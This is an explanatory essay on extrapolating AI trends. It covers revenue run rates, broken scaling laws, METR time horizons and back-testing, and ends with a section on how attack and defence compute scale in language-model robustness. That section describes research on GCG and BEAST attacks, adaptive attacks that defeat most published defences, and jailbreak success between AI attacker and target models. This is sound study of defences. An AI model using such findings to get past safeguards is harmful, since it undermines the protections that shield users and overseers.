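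The first two dates are two or three months later than Epoch AI's because the table starts from the reported run rates, while Epoch AI's dates come from fitted lines. A line growing 10-fold a year that reaches $43 billion in mid-August 2026 is at about $10.3 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's reported run rate was therefore already about 13% below its fitted line, as one would expect if its growth had slowed.

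Some readers thought even the slower rate was too optimistic. One commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expected Anthropic's revenue to grow 3- to 5-fold in 2026 and said the company would be lucky to match OpenAI by the end of the year.

### The crossover in March

On 6 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion. A week earlier, OpenAI had reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Muppidi, also writing for The Information, puts Anthropic's run rate at $19 billion about a month before the announcement, and OpenAI's at just over $25 billion at the end of February. If Anthropic's run rate grew steadily from $19 billion to $30 billion, it passed $25 billion in the last third of March.

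Anthropic had not expected this either. In mid-December it projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, and it almost reached that figure eight months early.

The next table compares the reported run rates with Epoch AI's lines, reconstructed from the two growth rates and a crossover at $43 billion in mid-August. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | Anthropic, line | Anthropic, reported | OpenAI, line | OpenAI, reported |
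|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 10 | 9 | 20 | 21 |
| Early April | 19 | 30 | 28 | 24 to 25 |
| Mid-May | 24 | 45 to 47 | 32 | about 30 |
| End of July | 39 | 65 | 41 | about 40 |
| End of September | 57 | 71 | 50 | almost 50 |
| End of October | 70 | 81 | 56 | not available |

The May figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* and from a company announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic's figures for September and October come from Ehsan's account of its latest stock-market filing.

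### Did the trends hold?

OpenAI's trend held well over the year. Its run rate fell 10 to 15% below the trend line in the spring but was almost exactly on it in September. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that the company expects $70 billion by the end of December, when the line reaches $68 billion.

Anthropic's trend did not hold. Its run rate more than tripled in about three months, a pace of nearly 100-fold a year. Between the end of July and the end of October, it grew at only about 2.4-fold a year. If it has kept to that pace since, it was back on the 10-fold line in early December. Comparing only the start and end of the year would make the trend look accurate, although the run rate was about 60% above the line in April.

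Both companies departed from their fitted lines in ways that brought the crossover forward, but Anthropic's departure mattered more. On the fitted lines, OpenAI would have led by a factor of about 1.5 in early April, but Anthropic actually led by a factor of at least 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, Anthropic's surge accounts for about three-quarters of that difference and OpenAI's shortfall for the rest. The surge alone would have caused an early crossover, since Anthropic's $30 billion run rate exceeded even the $28 billion on OpenAI's line. If Anthropic had grown at a steady 10-fold a year from $9 billion, it would have matched OpenAI's actual run rate around the end of September, much closer to the projected date.

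You and Bye suggest that the surge may have come from coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks, becoming good enough for wide use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it to the jump in OpenAI's revenue after it launched ChatGPT, which gave way to slower growth a year later. The earlier revenue data showed no sign of such a jump but did show evidence of a slowdown, so Epoch AI's better-fitting curve, which predicted a crossover in December, was less accurate than the simple one.

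The projection was therefore right that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI within about a year, and the large difference in slopes made that conclusion fairly robust. The month was less predictable. The fitted lines put the crossover seven or eight months after the start of the year, but it happened in less than three.

### Sales through cloud partners

Anthropic and OpenAI count some of their sales differently. Many customers buy Anthropic's models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. Accountants call the first method gross reporting and the second net reporting. The choice depends on whether the company is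 the "principal" in the sale, meaning that it controls the product and is responsible for delivering it, or an agent for someone else. Anthropic says it is the principal. An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business model can legitimately reach different conclusions.

In an internal memo in April, an OpenAI executive claimed that Anthropic was overstating its run rate by about $8 billion. Gizmodo pointed out that subtracting this amount would lower Anthropic's figure to $22 billion and put OpenAI ahead again.

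Anthropic's later filings suggest a much smaller correction. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese article on what Reuters found in the draft prospectus, reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, or $351 million in total. Cloud marketplaces brought in almost the same share of revenue, 48%, in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the fee also stayed the same, net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by 0.48 × 0.16, or about 8%. A source familiar with the company's finances gave Axios a range of 6 to 10%.

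Partner fees alone would explain an $8 billion overstatement only if the providers kept more than half the price of everything they sold for Anthropic. The memo also contains other objections, so its estimate may include more than these fees.

Reducing Anthropic's revenue by a fraction f delays a crossover by −ln(1 − f)/ln(g_A/g_O) years, where g_A and g_O are the annual growth factors of Anthropic and OpenAI. With Epoch AI's growth rates, an 8% reduction adds about four weeks and the memo's 27% reduction adds about three and a half months. The actual delay would have been shorter, because in March Anthropic was growing much faster than its trend.

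| Reduction in Anthropic's run rate | Early April, compared with $24 to $25 billion for OpenAI | Approximate crossover |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | Last third of March |
| 8% | $27.6 billion | About a week later |
| 27% (OpenAI's memo) | $22 billion | Late April |

Even with the memo's correction, Anthropic would have been ahead by mid-May, with about $34 billion to OpenAI's $30 billion. These estimates convert Anthropic's revenue to a net basis and leave OpenAI's figures unchanged. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to put its partner sales on a gross basis.

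The accounting rule could also have distorted the growth rates slightly, because the share of Anthropic's revenue from cloud providers rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025. At a constant fee of 16%, net reporting would have lowered a 10-fold annual growth rate to about 9.8-fold.

### Recorded revenue and a $20 billion correction

The crossover came later in recorded revenue than in run rates. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion and Anthropic's was $4.7 billion, even though Anthropic had the higher run rate by the end of the quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's revenue rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI's run rate of about $30 billion in May implies roughly $7.5 billion for that quarter, so Anthropic almost certainly passed OpenAI then.

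The filing can also be used to check Anthropic's announcements. If the run rate rose exponentially from $9 billion to $30 billion over the first quarter, the quarter's revenue should have been about $4.4 billion, close to the $4.7 billion recorded. The run rate is unaudited, and the filing cautions that it is not a forecast.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and an error in its reported run rate was larger than any plausible accounting adjustment. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that the run rate was nearing $70 billion, which would have put OpenAI almost level with Anthropic's $71 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the earlier figure to OpenAI itself.

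With the corrected figure, whether OpenAI is predicted to retake the lead depends on how one measures Anthropic's recent growth. Anthropic's run rate grew at a pace of 2.4-fold a year between July and October. If it keeps that pace from $71 billion and OpenAI keeps growing 3.4-fold a year from $50 billion, the two will be level again around October 2027. But Anthropic's recorded revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, equivalent to 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate its lead would keep growing.

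## How often scaling trends change slope

Anthropic's revenue surge in early 2026 was a break in its trend, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for breaks. Breaks seem to be small in the training loss of language models, but they are common and can be large in benchmark scores and in trends over time, which forecasts of AI progress often extrapolate.

### A power law with a break

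Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation for curves that change slope. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error or loss, x is the input, a is the floor and x₁ is the position of the break. Far below the break, x/x₁ is close to zero and the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with slope c₀. Far above it, the last factor is close to (x/x₁)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, and a small f gives a sharp corner. Each extra break adds another bracket and three more constants.

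In one of their tests, they trained a very small transformer on four-digit addition, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error followed one power law up to about 415 examples and a steeper one after that. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results up to at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the position of the break. With noiseless simulated data, they still needed results up to at least 415 examples.

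More runs below a sharp break don't help because the curve there is almost identical to the first power law. Suppose c₁ = 1 in the equation. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, then at half the break's position the part of the curve above the floor is already a third lower than the first power law predicts. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, it is only 0.01% lower. When single runs vary by 1%, averaging 10,000 of them would only reduce the noise to the size of that difference. At a tenth of the break's position, the difference is about one part in 100 billion. Extra runs there measure the old slope more precisely and narrow the confidence interval, but they don't reveal that the slope will change.

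Caballero's team compared the broken power law with four simpler equations on curves whose largest points they had held out. The broken power law gave the best predictions for 69% of 72 image-classification curves and 75% of 20 language curves. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, it missed the held-out error rates by about 0.4 to 1.3%, while a power law with a floor missed them by about 4 to 14%. Every curve the paper plots has at least one break, but its definition of a break includes very gradual bends, and the researchers chose the curves, so this result doesn't show how often trends change abruptly.

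*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to several inputs that change together, such as model size, data and training steps. The extended equation made the best held-out predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Most of the equations it was compared with were simplified versions of it, but one was the Chinchilla formula, which was never the best. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own training runs, the Chinchilla formula's predictions of loss were off by 1.7% and the extended equation's by 0.4%. In the running example, where the slopes differ by 0.005, a 1.7% error in one line would move the crossover by a factor of about 31, and a 0.4% error would move it by a factor of about 2.

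The new equation has the same limitation as the old one. In simulations without noise, it predicted the curve beyond a break only when some of the fitted points were close to that break.

### Benchmark scores that don't follow the loss

Forecasters often predict a benchmark score in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the second step for 46 tasks from an earlier study. They called a task predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

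score = a·e^(c·loss) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this criterion. The other 28 fell into five groups. As the loss improved, scores on some tasks got worse ("inverse"), some changed direction ("nonmonotonic"), and some stayed flat and then rose suddenly ("breakthrough"). The rest were too noisy to extrapolate or had no visible trend.

The share of tasks with real breaks must be lower than 61%, because a noisy or trendless task may have no slope to change. Some irregularity also comes from the experiment rather than the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the DataDecide models but not in the earlier study, whose models covered a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a smooth curve in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer choices.

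These details can also reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues took models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, and plotted their scores on CoQA, a question-answering test, against loss. RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on computer code, even though the models and their scores were the same in both plots.

Some trends reverse. In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Google researchers then tested a model trained with five times as much compute as any in the contest. On four of the tasks, scores kept falling with size. On six, they fell and then rose again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. Extrapolating from the contest's results would have given the wrong direction of change on those six tasks.

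### METR's time horizons

A well-known trend over time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first time human experts on a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI model several times on each task and fit the probability of success as

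p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human takes and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The constant h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are and not how long the model works on them.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that it might have doubled every four months in 2024. METR re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary, gives the figure after a later correction. The latest estimate, from November, is in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which takes it from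 The Information.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | From 2019 | About 7 months |
| January 2026, old tasks | From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| January 2026, new tasks | From 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| January 2026, new tasks | From 2024 | 89 days |
| After the March 2026 correction | From 2023 | 129 days (104 to 158) |
| November 2026 | Not given | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

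The second and third rows cover mostly the same models. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, because the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks their difficulty is distributed slightly differently, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

### Did progress speed up?

With the new tasks, the interval for models since 2023 excludes the long-run doubling time of 196 days, which is evidence that the slope changed. The interval from the old tasks included it. The evidence is also weaker than it looks because analysts chose 2023 and 2024 as starting points after seeing the data.

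Epoch AI tested other measures of AI capability and found acceleration on three of them, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, but it had too few early results for a reliable test. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because programs can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

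The time-horizon scale could also create a break in the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in February 2025 was an hour, so AI passed through this range at about the time the trend appeared to speed up.

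But the horizon kept growing quickly after that, reaching about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even 5.3 hours would mean a doubling about every five months. The scale can therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration but probably not all of it.

A second break may have followed. According to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders can't easily check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration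 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The time-horizon estimates don't clearly show a second break. The doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days estimated in January for models since 2024, though the tasks changed again between the two estimates.

### How a faster trend moves a date

In its first report, METR argued that such a steep trend makes forecast dates fairly robust to measurement errors. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, a predicted date would move by log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings, which is about two years at seven months per doubling. Known measurement problems are smaller. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, or about 0.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would move a date by two and a half months.

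An error in the slope matters more. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November 2025, had the longest measured horizon, at 320 minutes. Reaching a 40-hour working week, or 2,400 minutes, would take log₂(2,400/320), or 2.9 doublings. Counting from the release, that would happen after 20 months, in August 2027, if each doubling takes seven months, or after just under 12 months, in November 2026, if each takes four.

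METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached a time horizon of about a working week, so the faster rate gave a much closer prediction.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that gave some weight to both rates. In January 2026, the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the central estimate to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the central estimate within weeks. By November, the horizon was close to 40 hours, about twice what the older trend had implied for the end of the year.

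The newest horizons are also the least certain. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more had measured human times. Removing the publicly available tasks would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the recorded successes on the longest tasks to be illegitimate.

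The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The date on which AI can do a week of checkable programming may therefore be a poor guide to when it can do a week of other work.

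### Why some trends are more stable

Loss curves are the best evidence against expecting breaks everywhere. Caballero and Gupta's comparison includes five curves of language-model loss against training data size. A plain power law with a floor predicted the held-out losses with errors of 0.03% to 0.17%, about as well as the equation with breaks. An error of 0.17% in one line would move the crossover in the running example by a factor of only 1.4.

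In 2023, OpenAI reported a much longer extrapolation, which accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI could not predict every ability as well. On one of the inverse-scaling tasks, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Successful forecasts like the one for GPT-4's loss may also be over-represented, since developers have less reason to publish their failures.

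These loss forecasts had favourable conditions. Loss is an average over very many predictions, so a sudden improvement on one kind of text hardly changes it. A benchmark score, by contrast, may depend on a single skill and count only fully correct answers. The developers also used one recipe and measured loss on the same kind of text throughout.

Measuring loss or keeping the training recipe fixed does not guarantee a stable trend. On five machine-translation curves, predictions from the same power law with a floor differed from the held-out losses by 1 to 6%. In Xiao's comparison of training recipes, one recipe's loss diverged from its own fitted curve at about eight times the largest compute used in the fit.

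Trends over time usually lack these conditions, because developers change their methods. METR's trend runs from GPT-2 to models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning and can use tools. Anthropic's revenue trend likewise includes sales from before and after coding agents became widely useful. A new method is an obvious reason to expect a break, but it's hard to know beforehand how large the break will be or whether it will last.

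### Measuring forecast error with back-tests

Back-testing estimates how often trends like the one in question have failed. The forecaster fits the curve only to data from before some past point, then records how far the forecasts miss the later data at each extrapolation distance. Repeating this from many starting points, and for many similar trends, gives a range of errors for each distance, including errors from any trends that broke. The forecaster can then use the range for the same distance as the interval for a new forecast.

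For example, METR's original trend, published in March 2025, had a doubling time of seven months. The table extends that trend from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the last column shows how much earlier each horizon arrived than the trend predicted.

| Model | Months later | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 71 | 121 | 5 |
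| GPT-5 | 5 | 102 | 214 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 146 | 320 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 185 | about 720 | 14 |

The errors grow with distance, as expected after a change in slope. All four are in the same direction because they have the same cause, so together they count as roughly one observation of how the trend can fail.

A back-test mainly needs independent observations. If past and future errors come from the same distribution, the next error has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being larger than all n earlier ones. Using the largest past error as a 95% limit on the next one therefore requires at least 19 independent back-tests. A trend that began in 2019 provides only about six separate one-year forecasts, and with six, the next error has a one in seven chance of exceeding all the earlier ones. Pooling similar trends provides more observations, but the forecaster then has to judge which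 trends are similar enough. Scaling curves are easier to back-test than trends over time because researchers can fit hundreds of curves to small runs and check each against larger runs.

A fair back-test also uses the data as they stood at the time. METR later cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and a forecaster in 2025 would have had only the first figure. Choosing the equation after seeing the held-out data would make the errors look too small. Caballero's team avoided this by setting aside the largest points available for fitting, using them to choose the number of breaks, and then testing on still larger points.

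For a crossover, back-testing the gap between the two curves is better than back-testing each curve separately, because a break that affects both curves equally leaves the gap unchanged, while a break in only one curve changes the gap by its full amount. If past forecasts of the gap in the running example had typically been wrong by 1% in loss when extrapolating the relevant distance, the crossover would be uncertain by a factor of about seven either way.

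A back-test includes breaks as often as they occurred in the past, whereas the Bayesian forecasts described earlier ruled out further breaks in falling curves. The resulting interval may be too wide to be useful, and it could still be too narrow if a new trend breaks in a way that none of the past trends did.

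## Attack and defence compute in adversarial robustness

Attackers who try to fool language models and developers who try to stop them can both use more compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that when both sides did so, attackers gained more at every model size studied. But larger models were relatively harder to attack, so the paper suggested that defenders might have the advantage in the long run. It gave no model size for this reversal and no confidence interval. A 2026 reanalysis of the data supports part of the argument, but the model size at which the advantage would shift to defenders remains almost completely uncertain.

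### Training a model on attacks

Most of the experiments used classifiers, models that sort texts into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack changes a text to make the classifier get it wrong. The attack success rate is the share of texts the model classified correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. Texts it already got wrong are excluded so that a lack of ability isn't counted as a lack of robustness.

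Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on examples of them. In each round, Howe and colleagues used 200 training texts to attack the current version of the model, added the resulting texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

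The study covered Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion. Of the six classification tasks, two involved film reviews and spam, two required choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot conversations, and two were artificial puzzles about matching passwords and comparing word lengths. A seventh task tested whether chat models refused harmful requests.

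### The attacker's slope

The study's main chart covers Pythia on the spam task. For each model size, it plots the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 means the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. Every slope was below 1, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 41% more compute each time the defender doubled theirs.

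The curves for larger models lay further up and to the left, so with the same amount of defence compute, a larger model took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues argue that this shift matters more in the long run than the slope at any one size. If it continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

A simple formula shows how the attacker can be ahead at every size while the defender gains from growth. Let u be the attacker's compute and v the defender's, each as a share of the compute used to pretrain the model, and let N be the model's size. Suppose that

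u = k · v^s · N^m

where k is a constant. The exponent s is the attacker's slope at a fixed model size, and m measures how much harder larger models are to attack when the defence share is the same. All Pythia models had the same amount of pretraining data, so their pretraining compute is proportional to N.

If a defender doubles the defence compute without changing the model, the attacker needs 2^s times as much compute, which is less than double. If the defender doubles both the model's size and the defence compute, v stays the same and the attacker needs 2^(1+m) times as much total compute, which is more than double whenever m is positive. The formula assumes that s is the same at every model size, which is roughly consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that adversarial training improved large and small models at similar rates.

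The long-run claim therefore depends on m, which describes how the fitted curves move as models grow. Extrapolating it assumes that the curves will keep moving the same way for models larger than any in the study. Noise in each curve makes m more uncertain, as does anything else that changed between model sizes.

### Tasks and attacks that break the pattern

The effect of model size varied by task. Before adversarial training, the main attack, GCG, fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference.

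The effect of model size also varied by attack. For the same untrained classifiers, Howe and colleagues measured how quickly an attack's success rate rose with attack compute. On the spam task, it generally rose more slowly for larger Pythia models under GCG, but faster under a second attack called BEAST.

Adversarial training protected models against some new attacks but not all. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, which is weaker. The training attacks added text at the end of the input. When the added text came slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted the attack. Howe and colleagues ran that last test with only one random seed because it took so much compute, but the result is a serious problem for the long-run claim, since real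 attackers can choose where to add text.

### The defence compute a larger model needs

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reports a preregistered reanalysis of the Pythia data. The main question was how much defence compute a model needs to keep the success rate of a fixed-strength GCG attack at or below 10%.

On the spam task, defence compute grew as N^0.60 across eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78. Over that range, model size and pretraining compute each grew about 340-fold, while defence compute grew about 33-fold. Defence compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but each example took more compute.

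| Task | Exponent of defence compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

All four estimates are below 1, the value at which defence would take a constant share of pretraining compute. Canale classed the word-length result as undetermined because its interval was too wide after correction for the number of analyses.

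Canale also fitted the spam data without the largest model and used the fit to predict that model's defence compute. Both runs of the model fell inside the 95% prediction interval. This was a lenient test, because defence compute typically scattered around the fitted line by a factor of 1.8, so the interval spans at least a factor of ten. The fitted slope also seemed to rise with model size, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). If it rose above 1 in larger models, defence compute would grow faster than pretraining compute.

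A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep compute similar across models, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and the training attacks grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably inflated their compute and made the exponent too low. Kaplan and colleagues' long warmup distorted their model-size exponent in a similar way.

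For the four smallest models, which shared one recipe, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. This is even lower than the main estimate, but the interval is too wide to show whether the changes in recipe affected the exponent.

The results depended heavily on the attack used in adversarial training. When Howe and colleagues trained models against a much weaker attack, no model of any size reduced GCG's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were 15 to 35%, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

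### Why the two exponents differ

The attacker's slope from Howe and colleagues measures how the attacker's compute rises with the defender's when model size is fixed. Canale's exponent measures how the defender's compute rises with model size when attack strength is fixed. Both numbers are below 1, which favours the attacker in the first case and the defender in the second.

An attack with a fixed number of steps uses the same share of pretraining compute at every size, so u is constant. Under the formula, v^s · N^m must then also be constant, which makes v proportional to N^(−m/s) and the total defence compute proportional to N^(1 − m/s). An exponent of 0.60 implies that m/s is 0.40. The reanalysis therefore supports the claim that larger models shift the balance towards the defender on this task, but it doesn't determine the attacker's slope s.

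Even with that support, the point at which an attack would take as much compute as the defence is extremely uncertain. Suppose that s is 0.5 and that attacking one text takes a hundredth of the compute used to adversarially train the largest model. If developers keep the defence share constant as models grow, the ratio of attack compute to defence compute rises as N^m, and the two are equal when the model is 100^(1/m) times larger.

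| Canale's exponent | m, if s = 0.5 | Crossover, as a multiple of the largest model's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (lower limit) | 0.29 | 8 million |
| 0.60 (estimate) | 0.20 | 10 billion |
| 0.78 (upper limit) | 0.11 | 10¹⁸ |

With the interval from the four models that shared a recipe, the range would run from about 800 to more than 10³⁰.

The crossover also depends on how the attacker's compute is counted. Howe and colleagues count attack compute for a single text, but defence compute for the whole of adversarial training, which the developer runs only once. At a 2% success rate, an attacker would have to attack about 50 texts to expect one success. If the forecaster counts all 50, the attacker's compute in this example is already half of the defender's, and the central estimate of the crossover falls from 10 billion times the largest model's size to 32 times.

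### When more investment reverses the balance

Security researchers had already asked whether growing investment on both sides favours attack or defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure the balance as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a given level of success. They call it offensive scaling when this ratio rises as the defender invests more. An attacker's slope below 1 meets this definition, because the investment the attacker needs rises more slowly than the defender's.

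Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in some conflicts, rising investment first favours the attacker and later the defender. One of their examples is the search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose that a program has V vulnerabilities and that each side puts in enough effort to find x of them at random. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, which number on average

x · (1 − x/V)

This is zero when neither side looks for vulnerabilities, largest when each side finds half of them, and zero again when the defender finds them all. The table compares two programs.

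| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Usable by the attacker, V = 100 | Usable by the attacker, V = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | all 100 found, so 0 | 37.5 |

More investment starts to help the defender once each side has found 50 vulnerabilities in the first program, but only after 100 in the second. When each side has found ten, the two programs differ by only half a vulnerability. It would therefore be hard to predict from early data when the balance will reverse, even if the model were exactly right.

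In reality, V is unknown and changes as developers add code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear. Automated tools could also help defenders if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because the attacker would then have fewer left to use.

This kind of reversal requires the defender to eventually be able to cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for a ship defending itself against missiles. Each interceptor can miss, and large numbers of them would interfere with each other, so doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that hit the ship. It is unclear whether adversarial training can cover every route. A language model accepts an enormous number of inputs, and the failure against text added at the beginning shows that training on one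 kind of attack can leave another open.

The assumption that both sides invest may also fail. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the predicted advantage for defenders depends on companies spending money on defence. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the defender's spending also makes the attacker's spending more effective, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the balance between attack and defence sometimes shifts unpredictably, partly because AI developed for defence can also improve attacks.

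### Opponents who adapt

Scaling curves for attack and defence differ from those for training loss because attackers and defenders can respond to each other. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

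A curve fitted to one attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the compute an attacker needs, since somebody may find a more efficient method. In the illustrative calculation with m = 0.20, an attack that needs a tenth of the compute would move the crossover to models 100,000 times larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain too, if more efficient kinds of adversarial training change the slopes in their favour.

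*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how much a defender gains from finding and repairing more flaws once the attacker has reacted. In this model, a defender with unlimited funds can always spend enough to deter attacks, but deterrence is worth its cost only under certain conditions. The level of spending at which defence becomes effective can therefore differ from the level a defender would choose.

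Adaptation also matters when attackers are themselves AI models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Success depended mainly on the difference between the two models' general abilities, measured by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. The typical relationship was

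ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

where p is the success rate and δ is the attacker's score minus the target's, after both have gone through the same logarithmic transformation as p.

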